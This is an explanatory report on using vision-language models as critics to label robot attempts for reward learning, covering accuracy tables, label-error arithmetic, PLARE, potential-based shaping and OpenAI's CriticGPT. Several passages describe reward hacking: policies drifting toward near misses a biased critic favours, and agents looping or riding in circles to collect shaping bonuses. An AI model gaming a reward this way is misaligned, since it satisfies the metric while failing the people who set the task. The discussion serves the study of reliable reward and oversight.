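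| Task | Gemini 2.0 Flash, single question | Gemini 2.0 Flash, describes first | GPT-4.1 nano, describes first | MiniCPM-o 2.6, describes first | Phi-3.5 Vision, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Straighten a rope | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Move a glass of water | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Push a ball into a goal | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
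| Sweep a cube into a hole | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Open a drawer | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Minecraft: fight a spider | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Minecraft: milk a cow | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Minecraft: shear a sheep | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Minecraft: hunt a cow | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Average | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

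Chen and colleagues report that Gemini scored at least 70% on every task, but they counted only the better prompt for each task. With the single-question prompt, which they used when training policies, Gemini scored 58% on the glass-of-water task.

Describing the images first helped in some cases and hurt in others. It raised Gemini's accuracy by 14 points on the ball task and lowered it by 20 points on the spider task, with no difference on average. It raised the average accuracy of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, from 0.56 to 0.68. Phi-3.5, an open model with about 4 billion weights, did better when asked the plain yes-or-no question without descriptions. With only 100 pairs per task, an accuracy of 0.80 has a margin of error of about eight points, so many of the smaller gaps in the table may be noise.

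Some models were useless as labellers. Gemma 3, an open Google model with 12 billion weights, scored exactly 0.50 on seven of the ten tasks, as it would if it gave the same answer every time. CLIP, the model that supplies robot CriticGPT's vision encoder, can also compare images by how well each matches a description of the goal, but on the drawer task it was right only 7% of the time, far worse than guessing. Its scores evidently ran opposite to progress, so a policy trained on them would get more reward for the wrong result. A developer could discover this with a few dozen labelled pairs.

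All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and several are small, so the table is of little use for judging the best general models of late 2026. But it shows that accuracy on one task only weakly predicts accuracy on another.

### Rewarding the verdict instead of copying an analysis

Robot CriticGPT learned by imitating reference answers. This method, called supervised fine-tuning, adjusts the model's weights to make every word of those answers more likely. Most of the words in each answer are analysis, and the verdict is a single number at the end. A model can therefore improve considerably on the training objective by learning the template's wording.

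Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied imitation more broadly in *LLaVA-Critic*. They built 113,000 examples of judging answers to questions about images, with reasons written by GPT-4o. This gives more variety than a script, but the tuned model still learns to repeat another model's reasons. In the examples that compare two answers, the verdict comes before the reason, so the reason can't contribute to it.

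A newer approach applies reinforcement learning to the critic itself. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, took the 40,000 comparisons from that dataset and removed GPT-4o's reasons and the list of criteria. What remained was an image, a question, two answers and a label from a person or a GPT model. Their critic, built on the open model Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion weights, writes whatever reasoning it likes and then a verdict. The reward is

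*r* = 0.9 × *r*(verdict) + 0.1 × *r*(format)

where *r*(verdict) is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise, and *r*(format) is 1 if the reasoning and verdict are in the required layout.

The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), has the model write several answers to the same comparison. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Training then makes answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. If eight answers all have the right layout and six have the right verdict, each correct answer gets about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. If all eight are correct, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that comparison, so a dataset full of easy pairs is largely wasted in this kind of training.

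Wang and colleagues compared several ways of training the same starting model. The judging score below is the average of two benchmarks in which the model picks the better of two answers. The other score is the average of seven tests of general visual understanding.

| Training | Judging | General visual questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3 | 58.6 |
| Imitation of 40,000 comparisons with reasons | 62.0 | 56.0 |
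| Reward for the layout only | 62.6 | 57.4 |
| Reward for verdict and layout | 68.1 | 60.7 |
| Imitation of all 113,000 examples, then reward | 67.5 | 59.2 |

Training by imitation hardly improved the model as a judge and made it worse at general questions. Training with the verdict reward improved it at both. A control run that rewarded only layout shows that reasoning before answering accounts for little of the gain. However, the imitated comparisons put the verdict first, which may have hurt the imitation-trained model's results.

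Freezing the vision encoder did not prevent imitation training from reducing general visual accuracy. Wang and colleagues trained the language model alone, the language model plus the projection layer, and the whole network. Accuracy fell by about the same amount each time, to between 56.7 and 57.1. They did not test LoRA, which restricts changes to the weights much more.

Imitation worked for robot CriticGPT, which went from below chance to 0.999. The results probably differ because its verdicts followed one rule in one simulator, while the image dataset covers many kinds of question and several sources of labels. None of these studies compared imitation with a reward for verdicts on the same robot pairs. The reward would have the advantage of not requiring the critic to state distances that the video doesn't show. But it checks only the verdict, so a critic that reaches the right label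 through a false description gets the same credit as one that describes the scene correctly. With two options, a guess will also often be right.

#### Solving the problem before judging

*PhyCritic* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deals with part of this problem by making the critic answer the question itself before comparing two answers. In one example, a kitchen video shows a tray in the oven with the door closed. The two answers for the next step are to press the start button and to push the tray further in. The critic first concludes that the oven needs starting, then uses that conclusion as a reference when it judges the two answers.

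Training has two stages. In the first, the model answers 800 questions about physical scenes and gets a reward for correct answers. In the second, it judges 3,258 pairs of answers, and the reward gives a weight of 0.7 to the correct verdict, 0.2 to the model's own correct answer and 0.1 to the layout. GPT-4o prepared the labels by checking each answer against a known solution, so the better answer in every pair is the correct one.

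On a benchmark of 225 comparisons, accuracy rose from 51.6% to 68.0%. The first stage alone reached only 53.6%, so practice at solving problems did not by itself make the model a good judge. Training without the self-answering step reached 64.4%, or eight fewer correct comparisons than the full method, which is too small a difference to be sure the step helps.

PhyCritic's gains were also uneven. Its accuracy rose from 46.7% to 86.7% on scenes from RoboVQA, a source of its training videos. On RoboFail, a set of robot failures with no counterpart in the training data, it stayed at 57.4%, while an untuned GPT-4o scored 72.3%. RoboFail is the subset closest to the work of a robot critic, though PhyCritic judges written answers about a video rather than comparing two attempts. Training it also requires a known solution for every question, which Xiong and colleagues say is a limitation for open-ended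 tasks.

### Tune or prompt?

The cost of running or tuning a critic is rarely decisive. Chen and colleagues collected 50 labels per 1,000 steps of policy training, or 50,000 labels for a run of a million steps. Phi-3.5 takes 0.38 seconds per label on a single consumer graphics card, so it would need a little over five hours. A commercial model, at under a cent per label, would cost less than 500 dollars. Tuning now takes little compute or data as well, with PhyCritic using 380 training steps and 4,058 examples. Obtaining trustworthy labels for the examples is the expensive part, unless a simulator supplies them.

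A general model covers far more tasks than a tuned critic. The same template served for ropes, drawers and Minecraft cows, whereas tuned critics tend to be good mainly at what they were trained on. UnifiedReward-Think, a critic trained on general image preferences, scored 73.8% on a general judging benchmark but only 52.4% on PhyCritic's physical scenes, barely above the score of the model it was tuned from. The general model still has gaps that are hard to predict, so each new task needs a small labelled test.

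The best argument for tuning is its effect on close pairs, where it raised robot CriticGPT's score from 0.452 to 0.706. The critic that the Columbia team tuned on matched successes and failures also did far better than an untuned Gemini 3. Close pairs matter more as a policy improves, because its attempts become more alike. A developer who needs to train one policy to a high standard, and can collect its failures, has good reason to tune the critic.

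Newer general models can quickly overtake a tuned critic, however. On PhyCritic's benchmark, the tuned 7-billion-weight model beat GPT-4o (2024) by about three points, but Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) reached 78.2% without tuning. It makes sense to try the strongest affordable general model first, on a few hundred labelled pairs that include plenty of close ones, and to tune only if it fails. Either way, developers can reuse the pairs to test or tune the next general model.

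## Turning the critic's labels into a reward and a policy

Liu and colleagues fitted their reward model to the critic's labels with the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking items by paired comparison. It turns the difference between two items' scores into the probability that one is preferred to the other.

### From verdicts to scores

For two clips, σ⁰ and σ¹, the formula is

P(σ¹ ≻ σ⁰) = exp(*R*¹) / (exp(*R*⁰) + exp(*R*¹))

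Here σ¹ ≻ σ⁰ means that clip 1 is better than clip 0, and exp(*x*) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*. *R*⁰ and *R*¹ are the clips' total scores, each the sum of *r̂*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) over the time steps *t*, where *r̂* is the reward model, *s*ₜ is the robot's observation at step *t* and *a*ₜ is its action.

Suppose the reward model gives clip 0 a total of 2 and clip 1 a total of 3. The formula gives clip 1 a probability of 20.1 / (7.4 + 20.1), or 0.73. Training compares this probability with the critic's label using the cross-entropy loss:

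*L* = −[*y*₀ ln P(σ⁰ ≻ σ¹) + *y*₁ ln P(σ¹ ≻ σ⁰)]

If the critic chose clip 1, *y*₁ is 1 and *y*₀ is 0, and if it chose clip 0, the values are reversed. A label for clip 1 gives a loss of −ln 0.73 = 0.31, and a label for clip 0 gives a loss of −ln 0.27 = 1.31. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the average loss over all labelled pairs. A label for clip 1 widens the gap between the totals a little, while a label for clip 0 pushes the gap the other way almost three times as hard, so unexpected labels have the most influence, whether they are right or wrong.

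The label covers a whole clip and doesn't mark the step that decided it, so the reward model has to learn which steps matter from many pairs. If frames with a pressed button appear mostly in preferred clips, raising the score of those frames lowers the loss. This works less well when the label depends on something a sum of frame scores cannot express, such as whether the robot did two things in the right order.

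### What random errors do to the reward

Suppose one clip is truly better and the critic picks the worse one at random with probability *e*. Over many such labels, a share 1 − *e* favours the better clip, so the average loss is

*L* = −(1 − *e*) ln P − *e* ln(1 − P)

where P is now the probability that the reward model assigns to the better clip. Setting the derivative to zero gives P = 1 − *e*. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the fitted gap between the two totals:

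*R*(better) − *R*(worse) = ln((1 − *e*)/*e*)

The gap between the two clips' scores is about 2.2 when 10% of labels are wrong, 1.1 at 25% and 0.4 at 40%. The better clip still gets the higher score until the error rate reaches 50%, where the gap is zero. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) has the same arithmetic in reverse. Halving every gap in quality there lowers the share of labels a simulated rater gets right for a pair from 90% to 75%.

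The gaps can't all equal 2.2 when there are more than two attempts. If A is better than B and B is better than C, the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two. With a 10% error rate on each pair, the best fit has gaps of about 1.6, 1.6 and 3.3, so the order is still correct.

That result assumes unlimited labels. With a limited number, random errors make it harder to find the right order at all. *Provably Robust DPO* studies a method that trains a language model directly on preferences, and proves an error bound proportional to

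(1 / (1 − 2*e*)) × √(*d*/*n*)

where *d* is the number of policy parameters and *n* the number of labels. Keeping this bound constant takes 1.6 times as many labels at 10% errors, four times as many at 25% and 25 times as many at 40%. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), reward learning followed roughly the expected trend even though 33.6% of the labels were wrong, but it had 300,000 labels to learn from. The errors there also fell mostly on close pairs, because the simulated rater followed the Bradley-Terry formula.

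Venkataraman, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback*, directly tested the effect of wrong labels. They generated labels from the simulator's true reward, flipped some of them, and fitted a reward model to the result. They then used that model to train policies on fixed sets of recordings, which came from random actions, a half-trained policy or an expert. In the last column of the table, labels were more likely to be flipped when the two images being compared were more alike. The drawer figures are success rates, and the rope figures are total true reward.

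| Task and recordings | True reward | 25% flipped | 50% flipped | 75% flipped | Close pairs flipped more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer, random actions | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Open a drawer, half-trained policy | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Open a drawer, expert | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Straighten a rope, random actions | 20.9 | 18.1 | 14.6 | 9.2 | 17.6 |

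Venkataraman and colleagues conclude that the system is robust to 25% label errors. That holds for the drawer task with random recordings, but success nearly halved with recordings from the half-trained policy. At 75% errors, the drawer policies almost always fail unless the recordings come from an expert. A policy trained on expert recordings can do well by imitating them whatever the reward, so this test is weak evidence of label quality. Flipping half the labels removes all their information, so the success rate of 0.51 in the first row must have another cause.

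The last column is surprising because errors on close pairs should do the least harm. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) proves this for a method that trains a policy directly on comparisons. Clear comparisons keep almost their full weight if the error rate falls as the difference within a pair grows and always stays below one half. In Yu's experiments at a 25% error rate, flipping comparisons mostly on close pairs did little damage, while flipping them evenly across all pairs made the method collapse.

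The difference is probably due to what each method compares. Yu's judge compares everything that happens from a given moment on, so a near-tie means two attempts turned out about equally well. Venkataraman and colleagues compare single images, and two similar images may show successive stages of opening the same drawer. A reward model that puts these stages in the wrong order can still tell an open drawer from a closed one, yet fail to reward the robot for continuing to pull. Flip rates above one half on the closest pairs would make this worse by reversing their order.

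### Errors that all point the same way

The formula for the gap also applies to systematic errors if *e* is the error rate within one class of behaviour. Suppose the gripper hides the button whenever it stops just short, so the critic picks the near miss over a real press 90% of the time. With *e* = 0.9, the fitted gap is ln(0.1/0.9), or −2.2. The reward model then scores the near miss higher than the real press, and collecting more labels makes this wrong order more certain.

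Overall accuracy doesn't separate this from harmless noise. If 5% of all pairs contain a near miss and a real press, and the critic gets all of those wrong and the rest right, its accuracy is 95%. A second critic with the same error rate but randomly scattered errors produces a reward model that still scores the better behaviour 2.9 higher in every pair. The first critic's reward model scores near misses above real presses. Training on its rewards then moves the policy towards near misses because they score best, so they can become most of what the robot does even though only 5% of the test pairs contained them.

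Not every systematic error has this effect. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) found that Ovis2, an open vision-language model, chose the second image in at least 80% of comparisons on each of four Meta-World tasks. If software shuffles the order, this bias favours each attempt equally often. A critic that ignores the images and answers "second" 60% of the time, but is otherwise correct, is then wrong 30% of the time on every pair. The gap shrinks to about 0.85 but keeps its sign. If the newer attempt always came second, however, the same bias would become a consistent preference for newer attempts.

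### Robot CriticGPT's policies

Liu and colleagues used the reward model to train policies with DrQ-v2, an algorithm that learns from camera images and reuses stored experience. Each stored item contains an observation, the action taken, the next observation, the reward model's reward and a marker for the end of the attempt. The researchers trained for 300,000 steps on each Meta-World task and repeated every run with three random seeds, which determine a run's random choices.

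The CriticGPT paper reports that policies trained with the critic's reward model did better than the baselines on most tasks. Four of the tasks were absent from the critic's tuning data: reaching a point, reaching around a wall, pressing a button behind a wall and pressing the button on a coffee machine. Success on these four suggests that the critic's skill transfers to new tasks well enough to train a policy, not just to pass a test on labels.

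One baseline, LIV, is a pretrained model that scores an image by how closely its embedding matches the goal. LIV's scores were small and nearly the same for different states, so the algorithm had little to learn from. On the coffee machine, the policy trained with LIV reached the button by about the 10th frame and was still hovering there at the 200th.

It is less clear what the other baseline is. Liu and colleagues call it the environment's dense reward in their introduction, but in the results they call it a sparse reward that only marks whether the task is complete. Later they discuss an "expert reward" with step-by-step guidance, which fits the dense version. The difference matters a lot because a sparse reward is the same for every failed attempt, so the algorithm learns nothing until the robot succeeds by chance. Almost any useful hint should beat that. Outperforming a dense reward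 that uses exact positions would be much more impressive.

#### What three runs can show

Runs with a sparse reward are especially unpredictable. Müller and Kudenko saw some reach the goal by luck and then improve quickly, while many never reached it and stayed at zero. If half of all runs find the goal, there is a one-in-eight chance that three runs will all miss it.

If two methods are equally good, all three runs of the first will still beat all three runs of the second one time in 20, so even that result is weak evidence on a single task. The shading around the curves of Liu and colleagues shows the standard error, and with three runs a 95% confidence interval extends about 4.3 standard errors either way. The critic's reward model probably helped, because its advantage was consistent over several tasks, which is more convincing than any single curve. But, as with the tests of the labels,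 all this evidence comes from one simulator.

#### The plateau

The critic-trained policies improved quickly at first and then stopped improving. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a collapse of the reward model, which no longer ranks attempts in the right order in the later stages. They call this a crucial problem and were still working on it.

That is plausible, since a reward model becomes outdated as the policy changes. The critic's labels may also contribute, because late attempts mostly form close pairs. If the critic's errors are random, the formula above gives a reward gap of only 0.9 on close pairs, where the critic is 70.6% accurate, compared with 6.9 on ordinary pairs, where it is 99.9% accurate. If many of its errors on close pairs follow a pattern, some gaps will be reversed.

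One could tell the two causes apart by having the critic compare late attempts, then checking the reward model against both the critic's verdicts and the true labels. If the critic were right and the reward model wrong, refitting the reward model on fresh labels should help. Liu and colleagues do not report such a check. They also did not train a policy through the same reward model with error-free labels, which would have shown how much the critic's mistakes harmed the policy.

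### Training on preferences without a reward model

Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling* for PLARE, a method that trains the policy directly on preference labels. They leave out the reward model because, they argue, its errors pass into the algorithm's value estimates and from there into the policy.

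PLARE keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces each clip's total score with

Σₜ γᵗ α ln π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ)

Here π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) is the probability that the policy assigns to the recorded action, α is a scaling constant, and γ is a discount factor, usually just below 1, that gives later steps slightly less weight. A further constant adjusts the weight of the rejected clip. If the sums are −3 for the preferred clip and −2 for the rejected one, the formula gives the preferred clip a probability of 0.27, and the loss is 1.31 as before. Training lowers the loss by making the actions in the preferred clip more likely relative to those in the rejected one. This is ordinary supervised learning on a fixed set of recordings, with no trial and error.

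For each of four Meta-World tasks, Luu and colleagues drew pairs of clips from 2,500 recorded episodes, about half of them successful. They gave Gemini the first, middle and last frame of each clip and collected 10,000 labels, which took about ten hours. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over four seeds. Behaviour cloning imitates all the episodes, including the unsuccessful ones. *RL-VLM-F* fits a reward model to the same labels that PLARE uses. The last column shows PLARE trained on error-free labels.

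| Task | Label accuracy | Behaviour cloning | RL-VLM-F | PLARE | Error-free labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 70.0 | 61.5 | 67.4 | 84.9 | 87.0 |
| Sweep a puck into a hole | 69.4 | 49.3 | 65.1 | 65.5 | 84.0 |
| Slide a plate | 80.7 | 39.1 | 49.0 | 58.7 | 57.0 |
| Open a door | 70.0 | 57.5 | 65.2 | 70.9 | 85.0 |
| Average | 72.5 | 51.9 | 61.7 | 70.0 | 78.3 |

Gemini's errors reduced performance by about eight percentage points on average. Label accuracy was almost the same on three tasks, at around 70%, yet performance fell by 2 points on the drawer task, 14 on the door and 18 on the puck. The kind of error therefore seems to matter more than the error rate. Dropping the pairs that Gemini labelled as ties improved performance on every task, by between 1 and 5 points.

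PLARE's advantage over *RL-VLM-F* is less certain. Luu and colleagues tuned one of PLARE's training settings for each task and reported the best result. *RL-VLM-F* was designed for a robot that keeps collecting experience, and they acknowledge that its reward model may need more tuning here. PLARE trained faster, taking 0.4 hours against 1.3 on one graphics card. It also had the highest success rates on a real robot arm in two tasks, picking up a banana and opening a drawer, though each task had only ten trials.

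PLARE has no reward model to score unlabelled attempts, so it can't improve by practising unless the critic keeps labelling new ones. Yu's method collects new labels during training. It starts a group of attempts from the same situation and, at a few moments, asks a judge which attempts went better from then on. An action's credit is the share of comparisons its attempt won minus the share it lost. Fitting a reward model to the same comparisons gave no improvement in six simulated environments, and did worse where scores for single steps explained the comparisons poorly.

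Yu used a language model as the judge to train policies on a requirement that the hand-written reward omitted. All five runs met the requirement, but they completed the actual task, landing, much less often than runs with perfect comparisons. Early in training, nearly every attempt failed in a similar way, and the judge was close to guessing when it compared them. Robot CriticGPT would face such close pairs at the end of training rather than at the start.

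Learning from wins and losses also ignores how much better one action is than another. Yu gives the example of a safe action that always earns 0 and a risky one that earns 1 nine times out of ten and loses 20 otherwise. The risky action wins 90% of comparisons, so training favours it, even though it loses 1.1 on average. For a robot, the risky action might be a slightly faster movement that occasionally breaks something.

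### Labelling existing recordings

Venkataraman and colleagues also work from fixed recordings but keep the reward model. Their system, Offline RL-VLM-F, trains a reward model in the same way as *RL-VLM-F*, but on images from the recordings. The reward model then scores every recorded step. The implicit Q-learning algorithm uses these scores to estimate how valuable each recorded action was, and trains the policy to imitate the recordings, with more weight on actions that were better than usual for their situation.

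This arrangement avoids one possible cause of the robot CriticGPT plateau. The reward model scores only the recordings that its training pairs came from, so it never scores new behaviour produced by the new policy. However, the policy can only recombine what the recordings contain.

The labels helped most when the recorded behaviour was poor. With drawer recordings of random actions, the system succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 4% for behaviour cloning and 19% for the same algorithm with a constant reward. With recordings from a half-trained policy, the system succeeded 85% of the time and behaviour cloning succeeded 88% of the time. With expert recordings, both succeeded almost every time.

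They also applied the system to a real robot that pulls a sleeve up a person's arm, a task where nobody has a formula for the state of the cloth. They used data from 485 earlier attempts on people, some of them failures, and GPT-4o compared 4,000 pairs of images. In tests on a mannequin, the resulting policy and an imitation method both covered about 90% of the arm. When a second robot arm, held out to the side, stood in for the person's arm, the new policy covered 83% and the imitation method 32%, because the imitation method kept pushing forward and the sleeve caught on the forearm. Each figure averages 15 trials, five with each of three garments.

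GPT-4o sometimes failed to detect that the robot was still holding the garment and classified the person as already dressed, and it once described a hanger that wasn't there. It was also unreliable at comparing images taken moments apart, so the team compared only frames separated by a minimum number of steps. This makes the labels more accurate but removes the comparisons that would train the reward model to distinguish small movements.

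### Using the critic only for hints

In all these methods the critic's labels define the goal, so a consistent error changes what the policy aims for. Potential-based shaping keeps a separate task reward and uses the critic only to guide the search. The rule comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Each time the agent moves from situation *s* to situation *s*′, its reward becomes

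*R*′ = *R* + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

*R* is the original reward, γ is the discount factor, and Φ is the potential, a function that estimates how promising a situation is. The agent gets a bonus for moving to a more promising situation and loses that bonus if it goes back.

A small example from Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on that work, shows why the repayment matters. An agent pays 1 for every move and earns 100 at the goal. A designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal. Going forward now earns 2 and going back costs 1, so the agent gains 1 from every round trip and can do better by going back and forth forever than by finishing. If the bonus comes from a potential that rises by 3 per position, a move back costs 3 more. The round trip then costs 2, exactly as it did without any bonus. (A bicycle-riding agent in a 1998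 experiment really did ride in circles because it earned rewards for heading towards the goal and paid nothing for heading away.)

The general argument is that the bonuses cancel. Over an attempt of *T* steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

γᵀΦ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*₀)

because every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If the potential is zero at the end of an attempt, the sum is −Φ(*s*₀), which depends only on the starting situation. Every policy's total therefore changes by the same amount, and the best policy remains the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of bonus can change the best policy in some environment.

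Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, for several basic algorithms, shaping leads to the same learning updates as using the potential as a first guess at how valuable each situation is. A bad potential therefore acts like a wrong first guess, which wastes time until experience corrects it.

#### Shaping with a weak critic

Müller and Kudenko apply this idea in a system called VLM-PBRS. A small vision-language model compares pairs of images, and a preference model *r* learns from the labels through the Bradley-Terry formula. The potential is

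Φ(*s*) = 0.9 × sigmoid(*r*(*s*))

where the sigmoid function squeezes any score into the range from 0 to 1. Reaching the goal earns 1, so with a potential below 0.9 the bonus can never cancel the goal reward. At the end of an attempt the potential is zero.

They collected 20 labels every 4,000 steps and compared the results with training on the sparse reward alone. They also tried adding the learned score directly to the sparse reward, without the shaping formula. Accuracy excludes pairs the model called equal. Always choosing the first image would score 49.5%.

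| Task | Label accuracy | With potential-based shaping | With the score added directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave | 75.3% | Faster than sparse reward | Similar to shaping |
| Turn a stove knob | 70.2% | Faster | Hindered learning |
| Flip a light switch | 60.4% | Faster | Hindered learning |
| Press a button | 59.4% | Faster, also than a hand-written dense reward | Hindered learning |
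| Open a window | 54.7% | Faster | Similar to shaping |
| Open a door | 48.5% | Slightly better | Worse than sparse reward |
| Open a drawer | 47.7% | Slightly better | Worse than sparse reward |

In the last two rows, labels no better than guessing harmed the policy when they were used directly in the reward, but not when they went through the shaping formula. Each result is an average of five runs.

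Near-chance labels can improve training even if they contain no useful knowledge. In a further test on the door task, Müller and Kudenko replaced the vision-language model with simulated labels of fixed accuracy and ran each setting 20 times. Policies still learned the task when every label was wrong, although they started slowly, and every setting eventually outperformed the sparse reward alone. This is probably because any varying bonus makes the robot move around more, so it finds the goal sooner. A random potential would have been a useful control. The labels themselves began to speed up learning at about 60% accuracy.

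Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the guarantee covers only which policy is best, not whether an algorithm will find that policy sooner or at all. VLM-PBRS also keeps changing its potential as new labels arrive, and recalculates the rewards of stored experience each time. Each version of the potential leaves the best policy unchanged, but the algorithm has to learn from a series of different rewards, and the theory doesn't establish how well that works with neural networks.

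More importantly, shaping still requires a true reward, *R*. A simulator can provide the success signal automatically, but on a real robot, a sensor or a person has to confirm each success. This is practical for a door that clicks shut but less practical for a folded shirt. If a critic decides what counts as success, its false positives become part of *R*, and shaping preserves them.

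## Critics that help human raters: OpenAI's CriticGPT

In OpenAI's design, a person issues the label, so the label's quality depends on whether that person can tell the critic's true comments from its false ones. When a critic's verdict is instead used directly as a reward, no person checks it for errors.

### An earlier test on summaries

OpenAI first tried this design on text. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to imitate human-written critiques of short summaries. They then asked labelers to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Some labelers worked alone, while others saw eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. Those who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws.

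To check whether labelers were simply accepting false critiques, Saunders and colleagues had people write summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw and record what it was. Labelers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers of these summaries judged 71% of the critiques valid when labelers had help and 73% when they did not, so the longer lists of critiques were about as accurate. Help also lowered the average rating of model-written summaries from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

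A rater can only check a flaw that a critique names, but Saunders and colleagues suspected that their models recognised some bad summaries without being able to explain the fault. In their experiments, larger models did not clearly close this gap. On code, McAleese and colleagues later found that critics can also describe bugs that a classifier misses. They trained classifiers to tell whether someone had tampered with a program. In the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still described the bug about 54% of the time.

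### Training a critic on planted bugs

CriticGPT applies the idea to Python code and trains the critic by reinforcement learning instead of imitation. Most of the training data comes from a procedure that McAleese and colleagues call tampering:

1. A contractor edits subtle bugs into an answer that ChatGPT wrote, and describes each bug as if they had found it in a code review.
2. The contractor runs an existing critic on the altered code. The critic should miss each bug in at least one of three attempts, which keeps the bugs from being too easy.
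3. The same contractor compares four critiques of the altered code, three from language models and one made up of the contractor's own descriptions. The ratings, from 1 to 7, cover whether a critique includes the planted bug, whether it misses other serious problems, whether it contains invented problems or trivial complaints ("nitpicks"), and how good it is overall.
4. OpenAI fits a reward model to the overall rankings.
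5. The critic writes new critiques, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusts the critic to score higher.

In this loop, the critic is the policy being trained, and the reward model scores critiques rather than code. ChatGPT's training uses a different reward model.

ChatGPT's answers contain many naturally occurring bugs, but critiques of unaltered answers are hard to rate. The rater has to verify every obscure claim and may not notice what a critique has left out. Many answers also have no serious faults. With a planted bug, the rater knows at least one thing that a good critique must mention.

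McAleese and colleagues compared the ratings that different contractors gave to the same critiques. The contractors agreed most on whether a critique included the planted bug. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better when the code came from ordinary low-rated answers, and agreed considerably more when it had a planted bug. Such disagreement acts like random label error and shrinks the differences between critiques that a reward model can learn. Critics trained without any planted bugs did much worse on both planted and natural bugs, although GPT-4 rather than people rated the critiques in that comparison.

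The disadvantage is that planted bugs differ from ChatGPT's own mistakes. They were more severe on average than the bugs raters had reported in ordinary answers, and harder for people to spot. CriticGPT also learned not to mention several kinds of error that contractors rarely planted.

### Force Sampling Beam Search

A longer critique is more likely to mention the real bug, but also more likely to contain a false claim. McAleese and colleagues compare this to the trade-off between precision (the share of a critic's comments that describe real problems) and recall (the share of real problems that its comments cover). Reinforcement learning pushed CriticGPT towards precision. Its critiques of natural bugs could be less comprehensive than those of plain ChatGPT.

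Force Sampling Beam Search (FSBS) lets developers adjust the balance without retraining. Each comment in a critique starts with a marker that opens a quotation from the answer. If software adds this marker to an unfinished critique, the model has to quote another passage and find something to say about it. The search has four rounds:

- In round one, the software adds the marker, and the model writes four continuations. The reward model scores them, and the best two go forward.
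- In each of the next three rounds, the software adds the marker to both surviving critiques, and the model writes four continuations of each. The best two of these eight go forward.

This produces 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 candidates. In general, with *n* continuations, *k* survivors and *d* rounds, the number is

*n* × [*k* × (*d* − 1) + 1]

The final choice is the candidate, from any round, with the highest value of

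reward model score + λ × number of quoted passages

where λ is a length setting that the developer chooses. Suppose a critique with two comments scores 1.0 and one with five comments scores 0.4. With λ at 0.1, the short critique wins by 1.2 to 0.9. With λ at 0.3, the long one wins by 1.9 to 1.6. McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, which gave critiques with two, three, four or five quoted passages on average, and used four as the standard.

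Forcing the model to keep commenting encourages nitpicks, so FSBS relies on the reward model to filter them out. It also needs a suitable critic, since applying it to ChatGPT made the critiques more comprehensive but not highly precise.

Nobody knows which value of λ gives the best training labels. OpenAI would have had to repeat the labelling and training for each value to find out, which McAleese and colleagues considered too expensive.

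### How well CriticGPT finds bugs

On code with planted bugs, both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT with a suitable prompt caught many more bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers were contractors who produce ChatGPT's training data, and they reported a median of five years' experience with Python. Raters preferred the models' critiques to the reviewers' more than 80% of the time. McAleese and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to people writing fewer comments. Reviewers also sometimes lacked knowledge of a particular library, and some bugs were hard. The contractors had selected bugs that a critic sometimes missed, which if anything made the test harder for models. But the test compares CriticGPT with typical paid reviewers, and McAleese and colleagues accept that some people could do better.

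McAleese and colleagues also trained critics of several sizes and plotted how often each missed a planted bug. Extending the line for ChatGPT suggests that it would need about 30 times as much pretraining compute to match CriticGPT, even when CriticGPT doesn't use FSBS. They call this extrapolation naive, and it applies only to planted bugs, the kind that CriticGPT trained on.

#### What the 63% refers to

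The paper's abstract gives 63% as the rate at which raters preferred model critiques to human ones. In OpenAI's announcement, 63% is the rate at which they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's. Both are correct, because the two results happen to be almost identical. A table in the paper's appendix lists them separately:

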